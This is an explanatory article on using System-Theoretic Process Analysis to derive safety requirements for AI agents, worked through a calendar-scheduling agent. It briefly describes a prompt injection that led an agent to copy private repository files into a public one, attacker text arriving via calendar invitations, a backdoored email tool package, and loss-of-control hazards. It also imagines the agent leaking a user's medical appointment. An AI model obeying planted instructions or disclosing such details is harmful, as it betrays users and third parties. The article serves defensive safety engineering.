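# Deriving safety requirements for AI agents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

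## What STPA is and why it is applied to AI agents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for working out how a system could cause harm and what the system must or must not do to prevent it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, laid its foundations, and the standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use the method widely. Its use on the most capable AI systems is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

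STPA is one of several hazard analysis techniques. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* defines hazard analysis as identifying the operational scenarios that can lead to a hazard. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case condition of the environment, and a loss is harm to something a stakeholder values that the stakeholder finds unacceptable. Two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow are in a hazardous state, even if they usually pass each other safely. The analyst looks for these scenarios while the design can still be changed. Leveson's definition does not include estimating how likely a loss is.

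### Accidents without a broken part

Every hazard analysis is based on some model of how accidents happen, and analysts tend to find the kinds of cause that their model allows for. The older model treats an accident as a chain of failures. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. If accidents happen this way, engineers can prevent them by making each part more reliable or by putting a barrier between one failure and the next. They can also estimate the probability of each link and combine the estimates, provided that the parts behave the same way together as they do alone and that no feedback loops run between them. These assumptions were close enough to true for electromechanical machines.

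Hazard analysis that looks for component failures fits software badly, because a program does not wear out or crack. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. It attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, made when someone wrongly assumed something about what the software controls or overlooked a state the controlled system could enter.

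Her alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators, keep its behaviour within certain constraints. An accident happens when their control is inadequate. The causes can include broken parts, wrong information, poor design, and components that each work correctly but interact badly. STAMP is only a set of assumptions. STPA is the procedure for applying them to a system before an accident, and a sister method, CAST, applies them to accidents that have already happened.

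The usual teaching case is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that stopped communicating when it arrived at Mars in December 1999. Its computer had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the vibration triggered the sensors. The computer treated this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas write that engineers expected such false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. One possible reason is that the touchdown software did not need to be running yet, and the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

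*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes this as a control loop. The computer is the controller, which issues commands to a process. The command to shut off the engines is its control action, and the sensor signal is feedback. The process model sits between the two and is the controller's representation of the state of the process. In a computer, it may be just the value of a variable. Here the value was "on the ground" while the craft was still in the air. The command was right given that value, and Thomas notes that "no single component failed".

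The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, could name early engine shutdown only as the probable cause in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), though its review board had little doubt. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) attributes the loss to inadequate software design and testing. A design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly during the system test, and nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. Whether the software "failed" depends partly on how the word is defined, because it met its specification, but the specification lacked a necessary requirement and the software did not do what anyone wanted.

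The lander is weak evidence that older methods are blind to such accidents. Some weeks before the landing, after the loss of a sister craft, more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree for the descent that included a premature touchdown signal. JPL reports that the contractor's description of the software and its testing then satisfied them that there was nothing to worry about. Nobody took the next step of making "the engines must not shut off in the air" a condition and tracing it into the software requirements and tests. STPA emphasizes that step, but we cannot know whether it would have saved this craft.

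### How the older methods differ

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure to its effects on the whole system. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that would produce it. JPL's board regarded the two as complementary, since a bottom-up analysis can get lost in details. STPA also works from the top down, but the analyst follows a map of who controls what and examines commands instead of failures. Leveson sorts the results into unreliable but harmless behaviour, which only FMEA covers; behaviour that is both unreliable and unsafe, which fault trees and STPA both cover; and behaviour that is unsafe although everything works reliably, which she assigns to STPA alone. The lander's fault tree suggests that fault trees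 can also cover some of this last category.

The size of STPA's practical advantage over traditional methods is less certain than its developers' claims suggest. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost, citing presentations at MIT's own workshops. Writing in 2026, Leveson is more careful about comparing STPA with HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard technique, in which a team examines deviations from intended operation. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that the published ones often set experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners on very simple applications. The study she rates highest covered a single real fertilizer plant, which two expert teams analysed without knowing about an incident that had happened there. The argument for STPA therefore rests mostly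 on its account of what causes accidents, and it is strongest when the concern is interactions between parts that are working properly.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide the procedure as follows:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the system-level constraints, which are conditions the whole system must satisfy so that the hazards do not arise.
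2. Model the control structure, a map of who or what directs what in the system and what information comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard in a stated context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them, or keeps them up for the wrong length of time.
4. Identify the loss scenarios, which are accounts of why a controller would issue an unsafe command, or why a safe command would not take effect.

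An analyst can start STPA before a detailed design exists and refine the analysis as the design develops. Each result traces back to a loss, so anyone who later asks why a rule exists can find the harm it prevents.

None of STPA's steps is specific to machinery. Leveson and Thomas include the leak of sensitive information among their example losses, and the last three steps are the same whether the analyst is worried about a crash or about privacy. The method can therefore be applied to software that controls no physical equipment, such as an agent that manages a calendar.

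### AI agents and a calendar

An AI agent is software in which a language model works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that reads from or acts on the world, such as one that sends an email. The model chooses a tool and writes its inputs, the call runs, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then chooses again based on that text and everything before it, and the loop continues until the model makes no further call.

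Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that the risk in such systems stems less from single tool calls than from their combination. They cite an incident on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which an attacker planted instructions that led an agent to read files from a private repository and publish their contents in a public one. Coding agents routinely read files and publish changes, but here the agent did one after the other with the same data, and that caused the harm. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, makes it easy to add more of them, and each addition creates more combinations that nobody has thought through. The main reason to try STPA here is that STAMP describes this kind of problem.

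*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also applies STPA, in this case to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. It treats the model as one of several controllers, alongside a layer that validates the model's output and an on-call engineer. The hazards it identifies include a model call that isn't recorded in any log and a report that is emailed before validation errors are resolved.

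Doshi and colleagues work with a smaller example, an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. A fixed script would cope badly with this job, because a conflict often has no single solution and the people involved may need to negotiate. The agent has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes the details of an event.
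- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

Suppose the user enters an appointment for the next day, from noon to one, to treat a sexually transmitted disease. It conflicts with an existing work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent proposes moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent moves the meeting but discloses details of the medical appointment in the email notifying colleagues of the change.

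No attacker was involved, and all three tools worked as described. The user had given consent, but only to the new time. In ordinary speech, it is fair to say that the language model failed. But the lander's software at least had written requirements it could be checked against. Nobody had told this agent which parts of a calendar to keep private from whom, and that rule would still be missing if we called its email a malfunction.

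Doshi and colleagues use STPA to identify problems like this one before designing safeguards. They object to relying on a second language model to screen outgoing email for sensitive content, because the developer would have to foresee the problem to build the screen, and the screening model could still miss what an appointment's title implies or hold back harmless messages. They consider only agents with one narrow task, because they think it is difficult to say precisely what safe behaviour would be for a general-purpose assistant.

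### The full procedure and a shorter one

What they apply is an abridged STPA. The analyst lists the stakeholders, direct and indirect, derives what each of them values, and turns those values into losses. Next comes the question of which system behaviours could lead to a loss. Last, the analyst decides which losses are important enough to address and writes requirements for them. For the calendar agent this yields two: notification emails must carry only the essential details of the event, and the agent must promptly notify all other attendees of any change. Beside the handbook's procedure it looks like this:

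| Full procedure (2018) | Shortened procedure (2026) |
|---|---|
| Identify stakeholders, what they value, and the losses that follow | The same |
| State system-level hazards and constraints | Ask which system behaviours could lead to a loss |
| Model the control structure | No separate step |
| Examine each control action for the ways in which it can be unsafe | Left to the question about behaviours |
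| Explain the causes in loss scenarios | No separate step |
| Derive requirements from the constraints, unsafe control actions and scenarios | Choose the losses worth addressing and write requirements for them |

The opening is nearly identical. The compression affects the control structure, the systematic search for unsafe control actions, and the loss scenarios, which are most of what distinguishes STPA from careful brainstorming.

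The short version may do little harm when an agent has only three tools, since an attentive developer who asks how private information could get out will probably think of email. But the short version's question about behaviours turns up only what occurs to the person asking it. For example, the agent might email attendees a new meeting time before the calendar update has gone through. If the update then fails, the attendees have a time that doesn't match the calendar. The handbook's third step would lead an analyst to this case, because it requires checking every command for what happens if it is issued too early.

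An analyst who leaves out the loss scenarios learns that the agent can leak an appointment, but not how. `list_events` might return every detail of every event, whether or not the task calls for it, which would suggest giving the model less to read. Or the model might have good reason to see the appointment but misjudge what colleagues may know, which would suggest checking what it sends.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* is a five-page vision paper, and most of it concerns a later stage, where requirements become specifications that software can enforce. A shorter analysis is also useful in itself, since *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports that STPA's spread is limited by its cost rather than by doubt about its value. The short form of STPA may be a reasonable choice for an agent with three tools and one user. It becomes less suitable with every tool the developer adds,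 because the combinations multiply and the short form has no step that requires anyone to go through them.

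## From stakeholders and their values to losses

The full and shortened procedures both begin with a list of losses, and any harm missing from this list will probably be missing from the requirements too.

Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly, so that it can involve anything stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose. Their examples include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and a damaged reputation. Physical harm is not required, so a leaked medical appointment can count as a loss, just as a crash can, if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable.

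Their way of finding losses has three steps:

1. List the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators.
2. Have the stakeholders say what they value and what goals they have for the system.
3. Translate each value or goal into a loss. A fleet of usable aircraft, for example, becomes the loss of aircraft.

They also say that a loss should not name a component or a cause, which rules out "brake failure" and "human error". For the calendar agent, it also rules out "the model misreads an event title", since that is only one possible cause of a loss. A loss may depend on things outside the designer's control, such as how a colleague reacts to what he learns. If the analysts leave a loss out, they should record that decision.

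### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Doshi and colleagues keep this procedure and call the third step inversion, because the analyst turns something a stakeholder values into its opposite. Their main addition is to divide stakeholders into direct ones, who use the system, and indirect ones, who are affected by it without using it. For the calendar agent, the user is direct and the other people at a meeting are indirect.

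Leveson and Thomas already partly cover indirect stakeholders. They accept any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, and their sample list includes damage to objects outside a vehicle, which may belong to people who never ride in it. But the stakeholders they name all deal with the system in some capacity, so an analyst who starts from those names can easily stop at people who have an account or a contract. Using the word "indirect" helps the analyst look further. This matters more for an agent that sends email than for a program that only displays output to its user, because much of what the agent does reaches people who never chose to use it.

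Doshi and colleagues work out one value for the user and one for the attendees. The table below includes both, marked as published, and adds further values and two more stakeholders. These are the user's employer and a person named in an event that they do not attend. For example, the user's calendar might contain a meeting with the head of personnel titled "Ending Dana's contract". If the agent tells another colleague why that hour is taken, it harms Dana.

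| Stakeholder | What they value | Loss | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (direct) | Privacy | Private information leaks | Published |
| User (direct) | Keeping important commitments | The user misses an event because the agent moved or overwrote it | Added |
| Attendees (indirect) | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | Published |
| Attendees (indirect) | Their own working time | Repeated rescheduling breaks up their day | Added |
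| Employer (indirect) | Confidentiality | Business information reaches outsiders | Added |
| Employer (indirect) | Getting work done | A meeting that other work depends on does not take place | Added |
| Person named in an event they do not attend (indirect) | A say in what others learn about them | Others learn something private about them | Added |

The last row exposes a gap in the published example. The rule that Doshi and colleagues derive allows private information in notification emails if the user explicitly authorizes it. This works when the information is about the user, but it also lets the user authorize the release of information about Dana without anyone having to ask her.

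The table also puts the employer and Dana in the same category, even though the employer may have bought the agent and set its rules, while Dana may not know that it exists. Classifying stakeholders as direct or indirect separates them by whether they use the system and doesn't capture who has power over it.

### Where inversion goes wrong

Inverting a single value can yield several losses. For example, Doshi and colleagues invert the user's privacy into the leakage of private information. The most obvious case is disclosure, where an email mentions the appointment. The user's colleagues could also infer a good deal without seeing the event's title if the agent tells them that the user has "a personal matter" at noon every second Thursday. Retention is a third case, since a log of the agent's tool calls may still contain the title months after the user has deleted the event. A filter that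 searches outgoing emails for medical terms would address only disclosure.

These need not be three separate losses. Disclosure and inference cause the same harm, since colleagues learn something the user wanted to keep from them. One loss covers both if the analyst words it in terms of what people learn instead of what an email contains. Retention is harder to classify. If nobody has read the log, many users would say that no harm has happened yet, which makes the stored title a hazard and not a loss. A user who cares about deletion for its own sake would say that the loss has already occurred. Both users may hold the same value, so the analyst has to ask them what they would count as a loss.

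The opposite of a stakeholder's value is sometimes only underperformance, not a loss. Attendees value timely communication, but a ten-minute delay to an email harms nobody unless the email arrives when Bob is already sitting in the meeting room. By definition, a loss must be unacceptable to a stakeholder, but this criterion only helps if the wording makes clear when a delay becomes unacceptable. "An attendee learns of a change too late to act on it" makes this clear, whereas "delays in receiving updates" also covers harmless delays.

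Some losses that look like performance problems belong on the list, though. Leveson and Thomas include loss of mission and loss of customer satisfaction among their examples. If leaks were the only loss on the list, an agent that never sends email would look like the safest design, because it cannot leak anything by email. But that design fails to give attendees the notice they need, which should also count as a loss.

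Inversion also deals with one stakeholder at a time, so it doesn't show when preventing one loss makes another more likely. The user wants colleagues to be told little, while the attendees want prompt notice. A short, prompt email can satisfy both, but requiring the user to approve every email protects privacy while delaying notice. Other conflicts are harder to reconcile. The employer might value knowing why its staff miss meetings, and inverting that value produces a loss that the agent causes whenever it respects the user's privacy. Someone has to decide whether the employer's value belongs on the list, but the procedure has no step for this because it starts from whatever the stakeholders value.

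### How long the list should be

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give more detailed guidance on losses. They call their adaptation of STPA PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), and it covers systems based on machine learning in general, though none of their case studies involved an agent. They point out that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe. Nobody disputes that a plane should not crash. People do dispute which effects of an AI system count as harm, and the answer often depends on the context. PHASE therefore has the analyst check for three kinds of loss:

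- Safety-critical losses are death, injury, and damage to property or the environment.
- Performance-related losses arise when the system falls short of what people expect of it, or when someone loses money or reputation as a result.
- Sociotechnical losses are harms to people or groups that are neither safety-critical nor performance-related, such as the loss of justice, privacy or a sense of identity.

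Rismani and colleagues recommend using existing regulations, research with affected communities, and published taxonomies of harm to find sociotechnical losses. One taxonomy they use includes representational harms, in which a system reinforces the subordination of a social group.

Even for a calendar agent, checking for safety-critical losses reveals a health risk that is easy to overlook in the table. Suppose the agent resolves the conflict the other way round, leaving the meeting with Bob at noon and moving the medical appointment to three o'clock. `update_event` changes the calendar entry, but the clinic still expects the user at noon. The user arrives three hours late and may go without treatment. The table has a row for missed commitments, but few readers would connect it with health.

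The three kinds work better as a checklist than as a classification, because the label matters little as long as the loss is listed. For example, Rismani and colleagues label a physician's loss of credibility as performance-related in one analysis and a judge's loss of credibility as an interpersonal harm in another.

They write that the final list generally has four to six losses and should not exceed ten. They give no evidence for these numbers, which match the lengths of the lists in their three case studies. Leveson and Thomas set no hard limit.

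The main reason to keep the list of losses short is to limit the work that follows. Each loss can have several hazards, each hazard several unsafe control actions, and each of those several causes, so adding one loss can add a good deal of analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe STPA as labour-intensive and say that engineers mainly use it on safety-critical systems, with a focus on severe losses such as loss of life. A short list is also easier to rank, and easier for reviewers to keep in mind as they check dozens of requirements.

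The case for a broad list is that analysts forget people. Rismani and colleagues argue that opening an analysis with an explicit list of losses lets others see and challenge omissions. They concede that this cannot force an analyst to be thorough. Whether anyone catches an omission also depends on who reads the list. Dana will never see it, though a company's data protection officer might notice that Dana is missing.

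An analyst can keep a list short and broad by making the entries more abstract, but abstract entries are harder to use. In an example from Rismani and colleagues about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, one of the four losses is "loss of justice". This is broad, but it gives an analyst little help in working out which system states would lead to it. Merging entries causes a similar problem. If one entry covered the privacy of both the user and Dana, a team that had protected only the user could easily consider the entry dealt with.

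It seems better to keep the losses specific and to follow the advice about recording exclusions, so that a second list shows what the analyst considered and dropped. For the calendar agent, the first list could look like this:

- L-1: Others learn private information about the user that the user did not agree to share.
- L-2: Others learn private information about a person named in an event that this person does not attend.
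- L-3: An attendee learns of a change too late to act on it.
- L-4: Someone misses an important commitment, such as medical treatment or a meeting that other work depends on.
- L-5: Confidential business information reaches people outside the company.

L-1 and L-3 are more precise versions of the two losses in the published example, and the other three losses come from the added rows. The list of exclusions would include the annoyance of frequent rescheduling, which few attendees would call unacceptable, and the employer's wish to know why people miss meetings. It would also include the retention of event titles in logs, with a note to treat it as a hazard.

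### Who chooses and ranks the losses

Leveson and Thomas say that stakeholders must identify the losses before the analysis begins, and that management, government regulations or customers may define them. In the shortened procedure of Doshi and colleagues, the analyst makes these choices, and the analyst for a small agent is likely to be its developer. Most teams would probably work this way anyway, but a developer who doesn't ask any attendees has to guess what they value.

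Doshi and colleagues also judge importance later, only after they have looked at which behaviours could lead to each loss. This avoids long arguments about losses the agent cannot cause. But by then the developer may know which losses are expensive to prevent, and may be tempted to judge them unimportant for that reason. Ranking losses early reduces this risk. The ranking can also be used throughout the analysis, because each hazard and requirement can inherit the priority of the loss it is linked to.

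Whoever ranks the losses will tend to favour their own. If the employer decides, L-5 will probably end up near the top and L-2 near the bottom, even though the harm to Dana may be the most serious of the five. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result. They suggest that several analysts, perhaps chosen for their diversity, carry out the analysis and compare their lists of hazards and loss scenarios. This helps correct for one person's blind spots, but it helps less if all the analysts work for the employer.

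The choice of which losses to count can determine whether a car passes as safe. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader argued for counting losses that the car industry had dismissed, including injuries to pedestrians and the "second collision", in which the occupants of a crashing car strike its interior. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from Nader's book and from AUC, a common measure of model performance. Kroll and colleagues conclude that whether a technology is acceptable for a given use depends on how people define the losses, and they want those definitions open to democratic discussion.

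### Whether engineering language is too thin

Kroll and colleagues also ask whether encoding social and ethical harms in the language of safety engineering limits the "rich, thick view" of these problems that activists, researchers and policymakers want. A thick description of the leaked appointment might include the stigma of the disease, how Bob behaves towards the user afterwards, and the user's reluctance to book another appointment. L-1 records only that others learned something. Kroll and colleagues leave the question open, and otherwise view STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, favourably.

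One of their worries is that an analysis replaces what matters with proxies. In another case from their article, a model for allocating care to high-risk patients used the cost of each patient's healthcare as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

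The parallel with STPA is loose, because the cost of care was a number inside a model, whereas a loss is a sentence. An analyst can write that colleagues treat the user differently after learning of a diagnosis. Much of the lack of detail in losses comes from the habit of writing them as short noun phrases. Some comes from the method, because the later steps need a loss only as something to trace back to, and they work equally well whether the harm is humiliating or trivial. The vocabulary may therefore be detailed enough for finding out how a harm could happen, but not for judging how bad it would be, which ranking requires.

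One reply to the objection is to bring other people into the analysis. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, did this with Avola, a tool that a Dutch municipality uses to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola makes a recommendation by applying rules that encode the relevant laws, and a caseworker makes the decision. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them attended workshops in which they corrected and extended a draft map of the system, first alone and then in groups.

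The civil society staff added complaint channels that the city's public register of algorithms did not mention, and the municipal staff explained which political bodies oversee the tool. De Troya and colleagues then carried out the full STPA themselves. The part they published lists three losses: denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. They write that the register alone would not have revealed these problems.

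This is hard to believe for the denial of benefits. It is the first thing most people would fear from such a tool, and de Troya and colleagues use it as their example when they explain what a loss is. Inability to contest a decision is a better argument for participation. An analyst who inverted the purpose of an eligibility tool might well miss this loss, and it fits the civil society staff's doubts about how the city would handle complaints.

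Still, the study provides little evidence on whether participation improves the choice of losses. The participants worked on the map, STPA's second step, because the researchers considered the whole method too complex for them. No welfare applicants took part either. De Troya and colleagues use the term "indirect stakeholders" for the ombudsman's and civil society staff, who represent citizens affected by Avola's results but are not affected themselves. The researchers chose them because people who recognise an injustice often lack the legal or technical knowledge to make their case, and these staff can provide it.

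The ombudsman's staff gave the thin-language objection some support. They added the least to the map, and one said their work was about "the human interest" and called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". The other observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. Two people's remarks about a diagram are weak evidence, but these two hear from citizens harmed by the city's decisions, and a list of losses should make sense to them.

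Kroll and colleagues are also wary of participation. They describe "pseudo-participation", in which designers feel empathetic and users feel heard but nothing changes. They also cite research on the American AI industry finding that such consultation mostly collects commercially relevant concerns, usually starts late in development, and rarely includes people who are affected by the system but do not use it.

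Dana is one of those people. The developer could not invite her to a workshop, because nobody knows at design time whose name will appear in an event title. The closest thing her company has to an ombudsman may be a staff representative or a data protection officer. Either of them could read the five losses and the exclusions in a few minutes, and should do so before the developer decides which losses are worth addressing.

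## From losses to hazards and system-level constraints

The five losses on the calendar agent's list all happen to people, and they depend partly on what those people do. Bob learns of the medical appointment only if he opens the email. The developer can't control that, so the rest of STPA's first step works back from the harm to something the developer can control: the hazard, a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson writes this as a formula in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012):

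hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

### The parts of the definition

Because a hazard is a state of the system, the analyst first has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. In their example, a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, and the wind blows towards a nearby city. The designers can't change the wind and may have no say over where the city is, so the hazard is the release.

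The definition includes worst-case environmental conditions so that designers don't count luck as a safeguard. A chemical plant's release of toxic gas is a hazard even if the wind happens to carry the gas away from people. Similarly, an email to Bob that mentions the appointment is hazardous even if he deletes it unread.

A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want the system to enter. An aircraft in flight can crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft have to fly. Whether "the agent reads the titles of private events" is a hazard depends on the agent's task. Reading the titles is part of its normal work if it needs them to judge which of two events matters more. If it needs only the times, the designer can treat reading the titles as a hazard and eliminate it.

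Leveson allows analysts to word hazards as events, such as a release of chemicals, or as conditions, such as chemicals in the atmosphere, as long as they are consistent. Conditions suit email better because a message stays in the inbox after the agent sends it, and for a while someone may still be able to intervene.

### Sorting difficult examples

Developers often describe what could go wrong with an agent by naming the model, an attacker or the eventual harm, but none of these is a hazard in STPA.

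| Statement | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model hallucinates (makes up false content) | Cause | It concerns one component inside the system |
| A call to `send_email` returns an error | Component failure | It may or may not put the system in a dangerous state |
| An outgoing message contains information that its recipient may not see | Hazard | It is a state of the whole system that the designers can prevent |
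| A colleague learns of the illness | Loss | It is the harm itself, and depends on what the colleague reads |
| An attacker sends an email | Environment | The designers can't stop it |
| The agent sends an unsafe email | Too vague to classify | The hazard has to specify what "unsafe" means |

An analyst who lists hallucination as a hazard will look for ways to make the model more accurate. But an attendee could also get the wrong time because `list_events` returned old data or because the user typed the wrong date. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas define hazards without naming components and leave the search for causes to later steps. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* gives "produces faulty information" as an example of a hazard, but there the whole software system produces the information. A false sentence inside the system is a cause, and it creates a hazard when it reaches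 someone who may rely on it.

The recipient matters in the third example. Doshi and colleagues describe the dangerous behaviour as private information included in email. That description would also cover an email to the clinic about the user's own appointment, which the agent might have good reason to send.

The attacker's email could affect the calendar agent even though the agent has no tool for reading email. Some calendars add emailed invitations automatically, and `list_events` would then pass the attacker's text to the model. The designers should assume that such invitations will arrive. The hazard is what could follow inside the system, such as a calendar change that nobody with authority over the calendar approved.

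An error from `send_email` is harmless if the agent hasn't changed anything yet. If the agent has already moved the meeting, the attendees still have the old time, which is a hazard. A hazard can also occur when no component has failed, as with the leaked appointment.

### Moving the boundary

The boundary determines which hazards an analyst can express. For the calendar agent, there are at least three reasonable places to draw it:

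| What the system includes | A hazard that comes into view |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions and the code that runs its tool calls | The agent requests a message that its recipient may not see |
| All of this plus the tools | A message reaches an address that the agent did not specify |
| The company that runs the agent | The agent has more access than its safeguards were designed for |

The second row describes something that has happened. Postmark, an email delivery service, reports that someone published a fake package under its name on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package gave agents a tool for sending email. After 15 harmless versions, its publisher added a backdoor that copied emails to an outside server. The package appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version two days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server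 in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). An agent using it could have written a discreet email to the right person and still leaked business secrets.

If the tools are outside the system boundary, a malicious email tool is part of the environment. In the worst case, it sends every email to a stranger, so any email with confidential content would be hazardous. This isn't a useful hazard, because the agent has to send some of those emails to do its job. The analyst must either assume that the tool is trustworthy or move the boundary to include it. Moving the boundary makes sense because the developer has some control over the tool. The supplier writes the code, but the developer chooses the package and decides when to install a new version.

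*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a coding agent inside a frontier AI company and draws a boundary like the one in the third row, around the whole company. One of its eight hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. An analyst looking only at the agent's software could easily miss this hazard, because the company decides which model to deploy and which safeguards to use.

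The paper treats society as a higher-level stakeholder outside the boundary. If someone steals the company's intellectual property, the company suffers a loss, and society may face uncontrolled proliferation as a result. The paper argues that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. This is a reasonable choice, but it leaves the worst outcomes for someone else to analyse. The paper also accepts that other analysts would plausibly derive different hazards from the same sources, and says that the method lets others check such judgements but doesn't eliminate them.

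### Hazards and constraints for the calendar agent

With the tools inside the boundary, four hazards cover the five losses. Each one lists the losses it can lead to:

- H-1: An outgoing message contains information that its recipient may not see. [L-1, L-2, L-5]
- H-2: For more than *X* minutes, the calendar shows a different time for an event from the one that the other people involved have. [L-3, L-4]
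- H-3: The calendar changes in a way that nobody with authority over it approved. [L-3, L-4]
- H-4: The system keeps the details of an event after the user has deleted it. [L-1, L-2, L-5]

H-1 covers the secretly copied email, because the outside server is also a recipient. H-2 covers Bob waiting in the meeting room and the clinic that still expects the user at noon. H-4 covers old event titles in logs, which were set aside earlier as a hazard.

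H-2 includes a time limit, *X*, because what the attendees believe always differs briefly from what the calendar shows after a change. Without the limit, the hazard would include a state that the agent has to pass through to do its work. Leveson and Thomas use similar placeholders, such as in a constraint that an aircraft must begin to slow down within a yet-to-be-determined number of seconds. Someone has to choose the number, and the worst case doesn't determine it, because Bob could be about to leave for the meeting however short the limit is.

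Leveson and Thomas derive each system-level constraint by inverting a hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". They add a second kind of constraint for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If aircraft do come too close, the system must detect it and take measures to prevent a collision. For the first two calendar hazards, the constraints would be:

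| Hazard | To prevent it | If it occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | SC-1a: Every outgoing message must contain only information that its recipients may see. | SC-1b: If a message contains other information, the system must detect this and limit how many people learn it. |
| H-2 | SC-2a: Within *X* minutes of a change, the calendar and the people involved must agree on the time of the event. | SC-2b: If they still disagree, the system must detect this and get the right time to everyone before the earlier of the two times. |

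The second kind is more useful for H-2 than for H-1. If the agent moves a noon meeting to three o'clock and the email fails, the system has until noon to correct the problem. After a leak, there may be only seconds before someone reads the message. A company might be able to withdraw an email from its own mailboxes, but that doesn't undo the leak once Bob has read it. This fits the order of preference in *Engineering a Safer World*, which is to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely, then keep it from leading to a loss, and then limit the damage. For H-1, most of the effort has to go into the first two.

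None of these constraints includes a solution. "A second model must screen all outgoing email" would be a poor system-level constraint because it commits the developer to one design before anyone has compared it with others. Inversion therefore adds little information by itself, but it is useful because it turns a description of danger into a condition that analysts can try to break in the later steps.

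Leveson and Thomas also offer an optional refinement in which the analyst asks what the system must control to prevent a hazard. An aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground must control its deceleration, acceleration and steering. For H-1, the system must control what the agent writes in emails, whom it addresses, and what it writes in event details. Event details are easy to miss because the word "message" suggests `send_email`. But if the agent uses `update_event` to add "moved because of a medical appointment" to the meeting's description, every attendee may be able to read it.

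### A trail finder with 1,159 hazards

An analyst can go through four hazards by hand. Hong, Timperley and Kästner wanted to see how far an analysis could go if a language model did much of the listing. They chose a seemingly harmless application, modelled on a ChatGPT assistant that recommends outdoor trails using information from AllTrails, a trail website. A user might ask it for dog-friendly trails in a certain district. As far as they knew, the assistant had no safeguards beyond its instructions and those built into ChatGPT. They assumed that it would gain more functions and become popular.

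They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for each step, under human supervision. Their prompts encouraged it to consider indirect and less common stakeholders, and they arrived at 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They then turned what each stakeholder values into losses, which produced a list of 145, about seven per stakeholder. For example, users might lose accurate information, and developers might face high maintenance costs.

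The team then looked for hazards that could lead to each loss, deliberately going beyond the system boundary that STPA would usually set. This produced 1,159 hazards, about eight per loss, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. A person decided how fine the distinctions between hazards should be, and the model also helped merge similar ones, which left 50.

They took three of the 50 further:

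- The system does not personalise its recommendations effectively or adapt to what users want.
- The system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance and user feedback.
- The system lacks a way for users to withdraw consent or see their data.

For each of these hazards, the team collected 10 to 15 ideas for controllers, the people or programs that could control it. The ideas included collecting user feedback on recommendations, adding alerts to the dashboard, and building an interface for withdrawing consent. The team adopted some, changed or merged others, and drew a control structure.

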